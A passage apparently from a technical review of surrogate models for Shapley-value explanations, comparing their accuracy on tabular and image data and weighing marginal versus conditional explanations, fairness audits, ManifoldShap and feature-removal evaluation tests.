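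| Shapley-weighted surrogate | 13 hours 57 minutes | 1.8 seconds |

The sampling methods ran the original model 15,875,000 times, using 250 samples for each of 254 subsets for each of 250 predictions. With the normal distribution, this took about 9 seconds per explanation, so the coin-flip surrogate would make up for its training time after roughly 3,000 explanations. Most of that training time went on trying nine combinations of settings. Without that search, the surrogate would make up for its training time after about 340 explanations.

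The result depends heavily on how long $f$ takes to run. For a linear model, the same 15.9 million runs took about 3 seconds instead of 35 minutes, and the coin-flip surrogate would need to produce about 80,000 explanations before it saved time overall. FastSHAP's timings favour surrogates more because its image classifiers are slow to run. The per-subset regressions were faster to train than the neural surrogates and usually more accurate, so they are hard to beat with only eight features.

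### Real tables with seven to fourteen features

For real data, Olsen and colleagues used the test loss instead, averaged with equal weight over all subsets except the full and empty ones. They explained models that predict abalone age, diabetes progression in 442 patients, the quality scores of 1,599 red wines, and income in the Adult dataset, which comes from the 1994 census. The losses below can only be compared within a column.

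| Test loss | Abalone, 7 features | Abalone, 8 features | Diabetes, 10 features | Wine, 11 features | Adult, 14 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal removal | 8.679 | 9.144 | 0.196 | 0.145 | 0.041 |
| VAEAC | 1.182 | 1.180 | 0.128 | 0.093 | 0.027 |
| Best regression per subset | 1.169 | 1.185 | 0.126 | 0.071 | 0.026 |
| Random-forest surrogate | 1.281 | 1.311 | 0.143 | 0.085 | ran out of memory |
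| Coin-flip surrogate | 1.169 | 1.192 | 0.135 | 0.130 | 0.045 |
| Shapley-weighted surrogate | 1.244 | 1.320 | 0.154 | 0.170 | 0.085 |

On the abalone data, where the features have an average correlation of 0.89, every other method in the table does much better than marginal removal, which ignores correlations, and the coin-flip surrogate ties for first place with seven features. However, both neural surrogates have a higher test loss than marginal removal on Adult, as does the Shapley-weighted surrogate on Wine.

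The best method in each column gives a lower limit on the others' errors. On Adult, the coin-flip surrogate's excess is at least 0.045 − 0.026 = 0.019, so its typical error on the predicted probability of a high income is at least 14 percentage points. The Shapley-weighted surrogate's typical error is at least 24 points. On the drug survey, the corresponding error was 2 points.

Frye and colleagues had found the opposite on data from the same census, where their surrogate beat both marginal removal and the generative model. Several things differed:

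- **Training.** They chose the network's size and learning rate by validation loss and trained for 5,000 passes through the data. Olsen and colleagues used fixed settings on the real datasets to save time, and on Adult they trained the Shapley-weighted surrogate for 3,000 passes and the coin-flip one for 500.
- **Scoring.** With 14 features, 82% of all subsets have between 5 and 9 features visible, so these dominate a score that counts every subset equally. The Shapley weights give them only 36% of the training draws. The Shapley-weighted surrogate was thus trained for one mixture of subsets and scored on another.
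- **The original model.** Frye and colleagues explained a neural network. The Adult model was a set of boosted decision trees and the Wine model a random forest, and the output of both jumps when a feature crosses a threshold.

The original model probably matters a good deal, since it also accounts for much of the pattern inside the table. On Wine the original model is a random forest, whose predictions jump, and a neural surrogate has to reproduce those jumps with a smooth function. The random-forest surrogate had a loss of 0.085 there, against 0.130 for the coin-flip network, although both are single models that cover every subset. VAEAC runs the original model itself on generated inputs, so it doesn't have to learn the jumps. The drug survey's model was also a random forest, but its features are yes-or-no, so a smooth function only has to match it at each feature's two values. Olsen and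 colleagues recommend choosing a regression model of the same form as $f$, and their simulations support this, though the differences in accuracy there were tiny.

The evidence on whether surrogates are more accurate than generative models is split. The surrogate was more accurate on all four datasets of Frye and colleagues, by a wide margin on the one where the lowest possible error is known. In the later study, VAEAC was more accurate than the better neural surrogate in four of five columns. That study used a stronger generative model and did not tune its neural surrogates on the real data, so it doesn't overturn the earlier result. But it shows that training on the right loss doesn't make a surrogate more accurate by default.

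The single surrogate scales better to many features. Fitting one regression per subset takes 16,382 models for the 14 features of Adult, and each extra feature doubles that number. The boosted trees that gave the best loss on Adult took 35 days of processor time, and random forests took 98 days, while the coin-flip surrogate took three and a half days and VAEAC five and a half. Surrogates that need the written-out table have the same scaling problem as separate regressions, since the table for Adult would have had 491,460,000 rows. On the seven-feature abalone data, however, the coin-flip surrogate took almost four days to match the loss that one regression per subset reached in 2 minutes 15 seconds.

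Olsen and colleagues therefore consider marginal removal enough when the features are nearly independent. If the analyst knows roughly what distribution the data follow, they recommend a method that assumes that distribution, since it is the most accurate. Otherwise they suggest a generative model or a separate regression for each subset of features, and they reserve surrogates and VAEAC for data with too many features for separate regressions. They also note that a team can train a regression method while it develops the original model and release the two together, so that users get an explanation with each prediction. An analyst can try these options on one dataset with the R and Python package described in *shapr* (2025), which lists regression surrogates alongside the sampling methods.

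### A pretrained network in place of a trained one

Training is the slow step for a neural surrogate. TabPFN, a newer kind of model, needs no training on the new data. It is a transformer that its developers trained in advance on more than 100 million synthetic tables. Given a table of records with known answers and some new records, it predicts the answers for the new ones in a single pass, without changing its weights. Olsen and Christensen used it to estimate the conditional expectation. They run a separate regression for each subset $S$, giving TabPFN only the columns in $S$, with $f$'s outputs as the answers, and it predicts $f$'s output from those columns.

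They also tried three ways of using TabPFN as a single surrogate. The simplest gives it the complete records and marks the hidden features as missing only in the input to explain. This failed badly, with a loss of 6.501 in one version on the seven-feature abalone data, compared with 1.169 for the coin-flip surrogate. Olsen and Christensen suspect that the synthetic tables TabPFN was trained on rarely had whole columns missing, which would be the same problem that an ordinary model has with masked inputs.

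Masking the example rows too helped a great deal. But TabPFN's standard limit is 50,000 example rows, which have to cover every subset of features. That leaves about 197 rows per subset with 8 features, and only 3 with 14. The third variant therefore makes a separate table for each subset size, so that every table can use the full 50,000 rows. With 14 features, this gives about 3,570 rows to each subset of one feature and about 15 to each subset of seven.

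| Test loss | Abalone, 7 features | Abalone, 8 features | Diabetes | Wine | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN, one table per subset | 1.135–1.138 | 1.142–1.148 | 0.125–0.126 | 0.129–0.145 | 0.029–0.030 |
| TabPFN, one table per subset size | 1.163 | 1.175 | 0.155 | 0.148 | 0.032 |
| Best method of the 2023 study | 1.169 | 1.180 | 0.126 | 0.071 | 0.026 |
| Coin-flip surrogate | 1.169 | 1.192 | 0.135 | 0.130 | 0.045 |

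The ranges in the first row cover three versions of TabPFN, each with one or eight passes per prediction. Using one table per subset gave the lowest loss on both abalone datasets and on Diabetes, where the margin was 0.001. On the eight-feature abalone data, this method took about 4 minutes on a GPU, compared with nearly 12 hours of CPU time for VAEAC, though times on different hardware are only roughly comparable. On Adult, it took between 11 hours and 3 days, compared with 35 days for the boosted trees.

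Olsen and Christensen describe TabPFN as only marginally worse than the best method where it is not the best itself, which is fair for Adult but not for Wine. On Wine, its loss is close to double the random forests' 0.071, and some versions only match marginal removal, at 0.145. The two versions trained partly on real tables did better on Wine (0.129 and 0.130) than the others (0.142 to 0.145), but those tables may have included some of the test datasets. The researchers consider this leak minor because TabPFN would have learned to predict the labels, not the outputs of $f$.

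In the simulation with normally distributed data, the methods that assumed a normal distribution remained the most accurate, but TabPFN was the best of the regression methods, both with one table per subset and as a single surrogate. Using one pass instead of eight cut the total time from 210 to 64 seconds and made no meaningful difference to accuracy there.

With one table per subset, TabPFN must still make a prediction for each of the $2^d$ subsets, so it speeds up the separate regressions but doesn't remove their limit on the number of features. Olsen and Christensen propose training TabPFN once on tables with whole columns missing, but they have not yet tried it. An analyst could then use the same network as a surrogate for any original model by supplying that model's outputs as examples, without training a new surrogate after every update to the original model.

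### Images

For image classifiers, which have hundreds of inputs, the evidence comes from a patch-removal test by Covert, Kim and Lee. Networks fine-tuned on masked images had a lower KL divergence from the predictions on whole images than the five methods without fine-tuning. One of those five pasted in patches from other images, the closest method in the test to marginal removal. Removing patches changed predictions less on Imagenette than on the other datasets. Covert, Kim and Lee attribute this to Imagenette's large objects, which can often be recognised from a few patches.

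The test is good evidence that an unmodified vision transformer cannot return the conditional expectation just by ignoring missing patches. It is weaker evidence of how close the fine-tuned version gets, because fine-tuning minimises the same divergence that the test measures. The test may also understate how well marginal removal works. Marginal removal replaces missing patches with patches from other images and averages the predictions over many replacements. The KL divergence of the averaged prediction is never higher than the average KL divergence of the individual predictions. If each image received only one set of replacement patches, the test missed this benefit.

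The lowest divergence any surrogate could reach also changes with the number of visible patches, so a rising divergence does not by itself show that the surrogate is getting worse. This floor is zero when every patch is visible. When none are visible, the best possible output is the average prediction over the dataset. For ten equally common classes and a classifier that is nearly always certain, the divergence from that average is the natural logarithm of 10, so even a perfect surrogate's divergence rises from 0 to about 2.3 on Imagenette as patches are hidden. In between, the floor depends on how much the visible patches reveal about the classifier's output, and nobody has an independent way to compute that for photographs.

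### Large inputs without a known answer

Among these comparisons, the largest input used to test a surrogate against a known conditional expectation has ten features, all yes-or-no. The simulations have eight features. Frye and colleagues' outlier test had 20 features and a known distribution, but it did not include a surrogate. Olsen and Christensen restricted their study to data with few features so that they could go through every subset.

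For larger inputs, only partial checks are available. Richman and Wüthrich had 678,007 insurance policies, far more records than any of the other tabular studies. Their surrogate's loss against actual claims closely matched the correct loss with all nine features visible and with none, the two cases where the conditional expectation can be computed without a surrogate. For MNIST and the vision transformers, the test loss can be used to rank the methods but not to tell how large their errors are.

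This matters because surrogates have the fewest practical alternatives on image classifiers. With 196 patches, fitting a separate regression for each subset is impossible, and marginal removal is slow and produces inputs far off the data manifold. The good result on the drug survey may not hold for images, and on Adult a neural surrogate did worse than marginal removal with only 14 features.

The missing test could use the existing formulas for the normal distribution, which work for 196 features as they do for eight. An experimenter could compare a surrogate with the true average on a random sample of subsets, even though computing exact Shapley values would be infeasible. Simulated data of this kind would still be much simpler than photographs. Olsen and colleagues expect the accuracy of both surrogates and VAEAC to fall as the number of features grows, and they leave higher dimensions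 to further work.

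## Whether two models that agree on real data should get the same explanation

Because a surrogate learns only from real inputs, even a perfect one can give two different models the same explanation.

In a version of the two-feature example where the features are always equal, 50 of the 100 records are (1,1) and 50 are (0,0). The models $f(x) = x_1$ and $f(x) = x_2$ agree on every record and disagree only on (1,0) and (0,1), which never occur.

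The surrogates for both models train on the same targets, 1 for every (1,1) and 0 for every (0,0). If they also start from the same weights and receive the same masks in the same order, they become identical networks, with the same fitting errors. For the input (1,1), the conditional expectation is 0.5 when neither feature is visible and 1 when one or both are. Whichever feature is revealed first therefore raises the prediction by 0.5, and the second adds nothing.

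| Shapley values of $x_1$ and $x_2$ for the input (1,1) | Model $f(x) = x_1$ | Model $f(x) = x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional expectation | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Marginal removal | 0.5, 0 | 0, 0.5 |

The same holds for any number of features. The conditional expectation averages $f$ only over real inputs, so two models that agree on all of those inputs have the same value function and the same scores computed from it.

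If the features agree in a share $p$ of the records, the conditional scores for the model $f(x) = x_1$ are $(1.5 - p)/2$ for $x_1$ and $(p - 0.5)/2$ for $x_2$. The gap between the scores is $1 - p$, which is also the share of real records on which the two models disagree, so conditional scores distinguish the models only to that extent. At $p = 0.9$ the scores are the 0.3 and 0.2 from the original example.

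### Why the formula of a model can mislead

Frye and colleagues regard this as a strength. Suppose $n$ features all derive from $d$ hidden quantities, with little noise. In the abalone data, for instance, four weights and three lengths are tightly correlated. Every real record then satisfies $n - d$ equations of the form

$$\Psi_k(x_1, \dots, x_n) = 0$$

On a real record, the left side of each of these equations is zero, so a developer can add it to any of the model's inputs without changing the output. In the example, the equation is $x_2 - x_1 = 0$, and adding $x_2 - x_1$ to the first input turns $f(x) = x_1$ into $x_1 + (x_2 - x_1) = x_2$. Each model therefore belongs to a family with $n(n-d)$ dimensions, whose members have different formulas but give the same outputs on real data.

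Marginal removal gives members of this family different explanations because its hybrids violate the equations. A developer can exploit this to hide bias. If the first feature is a person's sex and one of the equations can be solved for it, the developer can replace sex in the formula with an expression in the other features. The new model makes the same decisions about every real person, and so has the same bias, but its marginal Shapley value for sex is zero.

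### Removing sex from a census model

To test this, Frye and colleagues trained a small neural network on census records of about 49,000 people to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. It was right for 85% of test records, where 76% of people were in the more common class. They then trained it for another 200 passes with an added penalty on how much the output changed when each person's sex field was switched.

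The resulting model agreed with the original on more than 98.5% of the data and was equally accurate. The marginal Shapley value for sex, combined over the dataset, fell to zero. The conditional values were similar for both models and still attributed some of the prediction to sex. Frye and colleagues computed the conditional values with their generative model, so the experiment supports using conditional values, which a surrogate estimates, but does not test a surrogate.

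Whether the penalty hid the use of sex or removed it depends on what "use" means. Frye and colleagues call it hiding because the decisions barely changed. A defender of marginal removal can answer that switching the sex field no longer affects the output, which was the purpose of the penalty. The 98.5% agreement doesn't settle this, since a model that used sex only in borderline cases could stop using it and still agree that often.

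### Model behaviour where no data exist

The developer's penalty was deliberate, but a model's outputs on hybrids can also be arbitrary by accident, as in Frye and colleagues' outlier test. They looked at subsets that hid all five features that make a point an outlier. When they filled the gaps from the conditional distribution, the isolation forest's outputs matched its outputs on ordinary points. When they used marginal removal instead, the outputs followed a very different distribution, because the splicing had created outliers. In the example they plot, the seventh feature, which was normal, scored higher than three of the five abnormal ones.

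They found a related problem when they used Shapley values to explain the predicted probability of each record's true label, then averaged the values over a whole dataset. The averages add up to a measure of the model's accuracy, so each can be read as a feature's share of it. In their artificial example, one feature resembles the severity of a disease, the other the intensity of treatment, and the label is death. Sicker patients get more treatment, and at a given severity treatment slightly lowers the risk. A decision tree reproduced this pattern exactly. Marginal removal gave treatment a negative share, as if the feature made the model less accurate, because the method put too much weight on rare combinations such as a mild case with intensive treatment. It also gave one feature a large negative share in a neural network trained on the abalone data. The conditional values were positive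 in both cases.

The negative shares are a problem for anyone who wants to divide up accuracy on real data, but less so for someone who wants to know how the tree responds to each input.

### What the explanation of an accurate model describes

Frye and colleagues go on to show what the conditional expectation becomes when the model is as good as it can be. If $f$ outputs the true probability of each label, $f_y(x) = p(y \mid x)$, then

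$$\mathbb{E}\big[f_y(x) \mid x_S\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[p(y \mid x) \mid x_S\big] = p(y \mid x_S)$$

The right-hand side no longer contains $f$. It is the probability of the label given the visible features, a fact about the data.

They checked this on the drug survey, where a random forest predicted whether a person had taken LSD. Its accuracy was 82.2%, and 57% of people were in the larger class. They compared the exact conditional Shapley values of this forest with Shapley values computed from the accuracy of their 1,024 separate forests, one for each subset of features. The two sets of scores agreed, even though the second was computed without using the forest being explained. Marginal removal gave different scores.

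The comparison covers scores combined over the dataset, so individual explanations may have differed more. It also uses exact averages, but a surrogate closely matched those averages on the same survey, which suggests that a surrogate would have passed as well.

For an accurate model, a surrogate's explanation mostly shows which features predict the label. Two banks with equally good credit models would get the same explanation even if one used income and the other used a column that tracks it. The explanation reflects something specific to a model only where the model departs from the true probabilities on real data. For example, if the true label is $x_2$ and the features agree in 90% of records, the explanation of the mistaken model $f(x) = x_1$ assigns 0.3 to $x_1$ and 0.2 to $x_2$, while the explanation of a correct model assigns 0.2 and 0.3.

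### The case for telling the models apart

Janzing and colleagues reject the conditional expectation as a target. If they are right, a better surrogate would only estimate the wrong number more accurately. Their argument starts from the difference between observing a value and setting it. In the always-equal data, observing $x_2 = 1$ implies that $x_1 = 1$ too, but setting the model's second input to 1 leaves the first unchanged.

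Janzing and colleagues therefore separate a person's real attributes from the numbers that a program receives. Real attributes may influence each other in complicated ways, but the program's inputs don't, and all of them are causes of its output. Setting some of the inputs doesn't change the joint distribution of the others, so the effect of setting the inputs in $S$ is exactly the average that marginal removal computes. This holds whatever the causal relationships in the outside world are. Lundberg and Lee had presented this average as an approximation to the conditional expectation, but Janzing and colleagues conclude that it was the right quantity all along.

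On this view, $f(x) = x_1$ ignores $x_2$, so any nonzero score for $x_2$ is an error. Critics of the conditional expectation have turned this into a further condition, called Dummy, which says that a feature must get zero if changing it never changes the output, whatever the other features are. The dispute is over "whatever the other features are", because it includes combinations that never occur in the data. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, changing $x_2$ alone always produces such an input, for example (1,0). Accepting Dummy therefore means accepting that the model's behaviour on impossible inputs matters.

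Janzing and colleagues also ran tests on artificial data with 3 and 10 features and on smartphone measurements of human activity. They used linear models because they could then state each feature's correct contribution, which they took to be its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. Marginal removal came much closer to this standard. But for a linear model, that formula is the marginal Shapley value, so marginal removal could only be wrong through estimation error. Someone who doubts the standard therefore has no reason to be persuaded by these tests, and the same is true of Frye and colleagues' outlier test.

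### Purposes that favour one answer

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that neither quantity is right in every case, and that the choice depends on whether the analyst wants to learn about a particular model or about the world that produced the data.

Their simplest example is the linear model $f(x) = x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$, where each feature averages zero and the input is (1,1,1). Marginal removal gives scores of 1, 2 and 3. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ have a correlation of 0.8 and $x_1$ is independent of both, conditional removal gives 1, 2.4 and 2.6. At a correlation of 1 it would give 1, 2.5 and 2.5, and the scores would no longer reflect the difference between the coefficients of $x_2$ and $x_3$.

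An engineer debugging a model usually needs the coefficients. Suppose the always-equal features come from two sensors, and the second one sticks at 0. The model $f(x) = x_1$ is unaffected, while $f(x) = x_2$ always returns 0. The marginal scores differ between the two models even before the fault, but the conditional scores don't. A surrogate would reveal the difference only after someone retrained it on records from the broken sensor. With a complicated model, the marginal scores are a less reliable warning because they average over many hybrids that have nothing to do with a stuck sensor. An engineer who has a specific fault in mind can test for it directly by running $f$ on inputs with that fault.

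A person who wants to know what to change also needs scores for the inputs that the model responds to. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict defaults on LendingClub loans. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value, then set up to ten of them to their averages, one at a time, and recorded how far the predicted risk fell. It fell far more when they ranked features by marginal Shapley values than by conditional ones.

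That result was close to guaranteed, because the log-odds of a logistic regression are a weighted sum, and setting a feature to its average changes them by exactly the feature's marginal Shapley value. Real applicants also can't always change one feature without changing others. The experiment does show how conditional scores could mislead an applicant into working on a feature that the bank's model ignores.

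Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, doubt that either kind of score is fit to guide action. They give a model with a single input, $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, where $x$ has mean 0 and variance 1. A person with $x = 1$ gets an output of 2, and the average output is 0, so the Shapley value is 2. Any change to $x$ would lower the output, because 2 is the maximum, but the person might infer from the positive score that raising $x$ would help. Since there is no other feature for $x$ to correlate with, the choice of removal method makes no difference.

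Chen and colleagues favour the conditional expectation for scientific discovery. They took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They fitted a Lasso, a linear regression that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking genes by conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal values, because a dropped gene could still get credit through the genes correlated with it.

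An Elastic Net, a regression that spreads its weights over correlated genes, did about as well with marginal values. It took seconds to fit, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop. A biologist who is free to choose the model may therefore not need conditional scores.

### Auditing for a sensitive attribute

Choosing between the two kinds of score is hardest for audits, because both can miss what an auditor is looking for. A lender might drop race from its model but keep neighbourhood, which can stand in for race. Marginal removal, by design, gives race a score of zero in such a model. The conditional expectation gives race credit if knowing a person's race helps to predict the model's output.

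Chen and colleagues show that this works even for an attribute the model never receives. They trained a linear model on a US health survey of 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body mass index to the features being explained, it received conditional credit, and the scores of the other features fell. Their calculation assumed normally distributed features, but a surrogate can do the same if it takes the extra column as an input during training and is still trained to predict $f$'s output.

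The credit is evidence only of association. In the data where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, $x_2$ gets 0.25 under $f(x) = x_1$ whether a developer chose $x_1$ to hide the use of $x_2$ or for other, legitimate reasons. Chen and colleagues note that an ordinary correlation analysis can also find proxies.

Kumar and colleagues prove that a feature's credit depends on which columns the auditor lists. Suppose a model has two independent features, $A$ and $B$, each equal to 1 half the time, and returns 1 only when both are 1. For the input (1,1), each feature gets a credit of 0.375. Adding a column $C$ that always equals $B$ doesn't change the model's outputs.

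| Conditional Shapley value | $A$ | $B$ | $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the copy | 0.375 | 0.375 | – |
| With the copy | 0.417 | 0.167 | 0.167 |

Suppose $B$ is a sensitive attribute and $C$ an innocuous one that matches it perfectly. Two auditors of the same model would then report different scores for $B$: 0.375 if they leave $C$ out and 0.167 if they include it. Adding the scores of $B$ and $C$ doesn't fix this, because the sum is 0.333. Marginal removal avoids the problem when the model ignores $C$, because $C$ then gets zero and the other scores don't change.

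Kumar and colleagues call the choice between marginal and conditional explanations a "catch-22". They describe an attack by Slack and colleagues (2020), who built models that discriminate on real inputs but make unbiased predictions on the hybrid inputs that KernelSHAP creates, so the marginal explanations look fair. An exact conditional explanation is immune to this attack because it never uses the hybrids. This is a strong argument for using a surrogate when an auditor suspects deliberate concealment, provided the surrogate fits well.

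### ManifoldShap, a middle course

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, try to keep the causal reading of marginal removal and the resistance to manipulation. (Blöbaum and Minorics are also two of the three authors of the causal argument above.) Their method, ManifoldShap, creates hybrids as marginal removal does, throws away those that fall outside a chosen region $\mathcal{Z}$ of plausible inputs, and averages $f$ over the rest. When the program's inputs don't influence one another, the value function is

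$$v(S) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\,\mathbb{1}\{(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \in \mathcal{Z}\}\big]}{\mathbb{P}\big((x_S, X_{\bar S}) \in \mathcal{Z}\big)}$$

where $X_{\bar S}$ stands for hidden features drawn from the data, and $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 for a hybrid inside the region and 0 otherwise. Finding the region takes another model, such as an estimate of the data's density or a classifier that separates real records from altered ones.

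If two models differ by at most $\delta$ inside the region, their ManifoldShap value functions also differ by at most $\delta$, whatever the models do outside it. So ManifoldShap also gives the same explanation to models that agree on the region. Its guarantee covers near-agreement better than the conditional expectation does, because two models that agree on 99% of the data can have very different averages if their outputs on the remaining 1% are far enough apart. If the outputs are probabilities, which can't differ by more than 1, the averages over the whole dataset differ by at most 0.01, but a partial input found only in that 1% could still get a completely different value.

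The choice of region matters a lot when features are closely related. In the earlier example, $x_1$ and $x_2$ agree in 90% of the records, $f(x) = x_1$, and the input is (1,1). The mismatched pairs (1,0) and (0,1) each make up 5% of the data, and the analyst has to decide whether they are plausible.

| Shapley values | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| ManifoldShap, mismatched pairs allowed | 0.5 | 0 |
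| ManifoldShap, mismatched pairs excluded | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Conditional expectation | 0.3 | 0.2 |

ManifoldShap equals marginal removal when the pairs are allowed. When they are excluded, it gives the unused feature more credit than the conditional expectation does. Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge that the causal reading weakens when the region is small compared with the whole input space. That is also when hybrids do the most harm and analysts most need the compromise.

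An earlier compromise, by Yeh and colleagues (2022), multiplies the model's output by the density of the data. Taufiq and colleagues show that this can fail. If $f(x) = \exp(x_1^2/2)$ and the two features are independent standard normals, the density cancels the dependence on $x_1$, so $x_1$ gets a score of zero even though it is the only feature $f$ depends on.

### A surrogate with a different target

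Taufiq and colleagues suggest, as one way to compute ManifoldShap, a surrogate of its own. One training step goes as follows.

1. Draw a record and a mask, and keep the record's visible features.
2. Fill the hidden features from another record, and repeat until the hybrid lies inside the region.
3. Run $f$ on the hybrid.
4. Train $g$, which receives only the visible features, to match that output.

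Minimizing squared error again leads $g$ to the average of its targets, which is now the ManifoldShap value function. If the region includes every possible input, no hybrid is rejected and $g$ learns marginal removal instead. In the always-equal example, a surrogate trained that way would give $f(x) = x_1$ and $f(x) = x_2$ different explanations. The identical explanations therefore come from the usual choice of training target, not from having a second network. Changing the target requires running $f$ on every new hybrid, whereas ordinary surrogate training runs it once per record. The targets also again include $f$'s outputs on inputs that no record contains.

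### ManifoldShap against a conditional surrogate

Taufiq and colleagues simulated two features with a correlation of 0.85 and a model that used only the first, then counted how often each method gave the second feature the larger score. They repeated the test after changing the model on the rarest 0.1% of inputs, which left its measured error at zero.

| Share of 500 inputs where the unused feature ranks first | Original model | Altered model |
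|---|---|---|
| Marginal removal | 0% | over 50% |
| ManifoldShap | 4% | about 10% |
| Conditional expectation | over 30% | higher than ManifoldShap |

They also ran Slack and colleagues' attack on records of 6,172 criminal defendants and on crime data for US communities. Their classifier used only race on plausible inputs. On other inputs, it used two invented columns that they had made to correlate with race. Marginal removal ranked an invented column first more often than race. So did the conditional expectation, which they estimated with a surrogate trained as Frye and colleagues recommend. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most people and never ranked an invented column first.

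Correlation alone can't explain the surrogate's failure, though Taufiq and colleagues blame it. If race determines a yes-or-no output on every real record, revealing race moves the prediction to 0 or 1. Another column revealed in its place could move the prediction at most as far, and it adds nothing once race is visible. An exact conditional calculation would therefore never give an invented column more credit towards the prediction than race. More likely causes are errors in the surrogate, or real records that the region wrongly excluded, which the classifier then decided using the invented columns. The experiment is a reason for caution about using a trained surrogate for auditing, but weaker evidence against the conditional expectation.

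### Replies from 2025 and 2026

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) sharpens the theoretical case against marginal scores. For data on a low-dimensional manifold, it gives a class of models for which marginal SHAP values are uninformative, meaning that they do not narrow down what the model could be. Whatever a candidate model does on the data, one can set its values elsewhere so that it produces the given explanation. The proof alters the model off the data, which leaves the conditional expectation unchanged, so it does not extend to conditional scores. It also does not establish that conditional scores are informative.

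*InstaSHAP* (2025) uses conditional values throughout, arguing that the baseline and marginal versions overemphasise a model's algebraic structure. The developers of *shapr* likewise think a model's output at implausible inputs has little practical relevance. However, the most widely used software packages compute marginal values, according to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026). Analysts in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* found a marginal variant the clearest, and the paper suggests that people may find it easier to reason about the model alone than about complex distributions.

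Much like Chen and colleagues six years earlier, Sarpong and Commey assign marginal values to debugging and finding out how a model works, and conditional values to measuring how well a feature predicts under the observed data. They also report a disagreement within this scheme, with Aas, Jullum and Løland preferring conditional values for risk management because marginal values can be implausibly large when features are highly correlated.

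An auditor can use both marginal and conditional values. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) runs its test for unequal treatment with both on four prediction tasks from US census data. In the example where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, an auditor who saw marginal scores of 0.5 and 0 and conditional scores of 0.25 and 0.25 could infer that the model takes its answer from $x_1$ and that $x_2$ carries the same information.

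## Whether feature-removal tests can show that an explanation is right

An auditor with both marginal and conditional scores cannot check either set against a list of correct scores, because no such list exists for a real classifier. Researchers therefore test explanations indirectly, by hiding the highest-ranked features and recording how the prediction changes.

The deletion scores given earlier for ViT Shapley come from such a test, and the insertion scores come from the reverse test, which reveals features instead of removing them. Each score is the area under the curve formed by the predictions after each step, so a good ranking has a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

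In the two-feature example, $f(x) = x_1$ and the features agree in 90% of records. Under the conditional expectation, an insertion test on the input (1,1) gives 0.5, 1 and 1 if it reveals $x_1$ first, and 0.5, 0.9 and 1 if it reveals $x_2$ first. The ranking that puts $x_1$ first gets the higher score.

The middle value of each curve is a prediction from part of an input, which $f$ cannot make. The test therefore needs its own rule for handling hidden features, and the choice of rule can determine which explanation scores best.

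### Retraining the model for each explanation

The convention that takes the least computation is to grey out the hidden pixels and run the original model. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how misleading this can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. A standard image classifier labelled 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. A new copy of the network, trained on photographs altered in the same way, reached 63.53%. About five-sixths of the original drop therefore came from the unfamiliar grey pixels rather than the missing information.

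Their test, ROAR (short for "remove and retrain"), works as follows.

1. Compute an explanation for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace a chosen share of the top-ranked pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Lower accuracy means a better explanation.

"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" tests a feature ranking by removing the top-ranked features, retraining the model and measuring how far accuracy falls. The paper first checked this method on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, using a ranking that deliberately put the 12 useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell early, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, it held until all 12 were gone. On photographs,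 the basic gradient methods did no better than a random ranking, while two methods that combine 15 noisy versions of a gradient map did much better.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one the explanation describes. They argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. If accuracy holds, another feature may carry the same information. In the version of the example where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, a model retrained without $x_1$ uses $x_2$ and loses no accuracy. The marginal explanation of $f(x) = x_1$, which gives all the credit to $x_1$, would look worthless until the test removed both features.

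### Evaluators trained by the surrogate's recipe

ROAR needs new networks for every explanation method and every share of pixels removed. An evaluator model takes less computation because a researcher trains it once on random masks and then uses it to score every explanation. Jethani and colleagues tested FastSHAP this way. Their evaluator learns to reproduce $f$'s output from a random subset of image regions. They describe its training procedure as "analogous" to the surrogate's, except that it draws each mask by coin flips instead of from the Shapley kernel.

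They labelled 1,000 images with $f$'s most likely class, then measured how often the evaluator predicted that class as they revealed the top-ranked regions (inclusion) or hid them (exclusion).

| | CIFAR-10 inclusion | CIFAR-10 exclusion | Imagenette inclusion | Imagenette exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| KernelSHAP, zero baseline | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
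| KernelSHAP, surrogate | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| GradCAM | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.52 |

The two KernelSHAP rows use the same estimator with the same default settings and differ only in how they treat hidden regions. The surrogate improves all four scores, but this may not mean that it produces better explanations, because the evaluator has the same training target as the surrogate and is trained in nearly the same way. KernelSHAP with a zero baseline estimates how $f$ responds to blacked-out regions. Even a perfect estimate could score worse, because the evaluator was not trained to respond to blacked-out regions as $f$ does.

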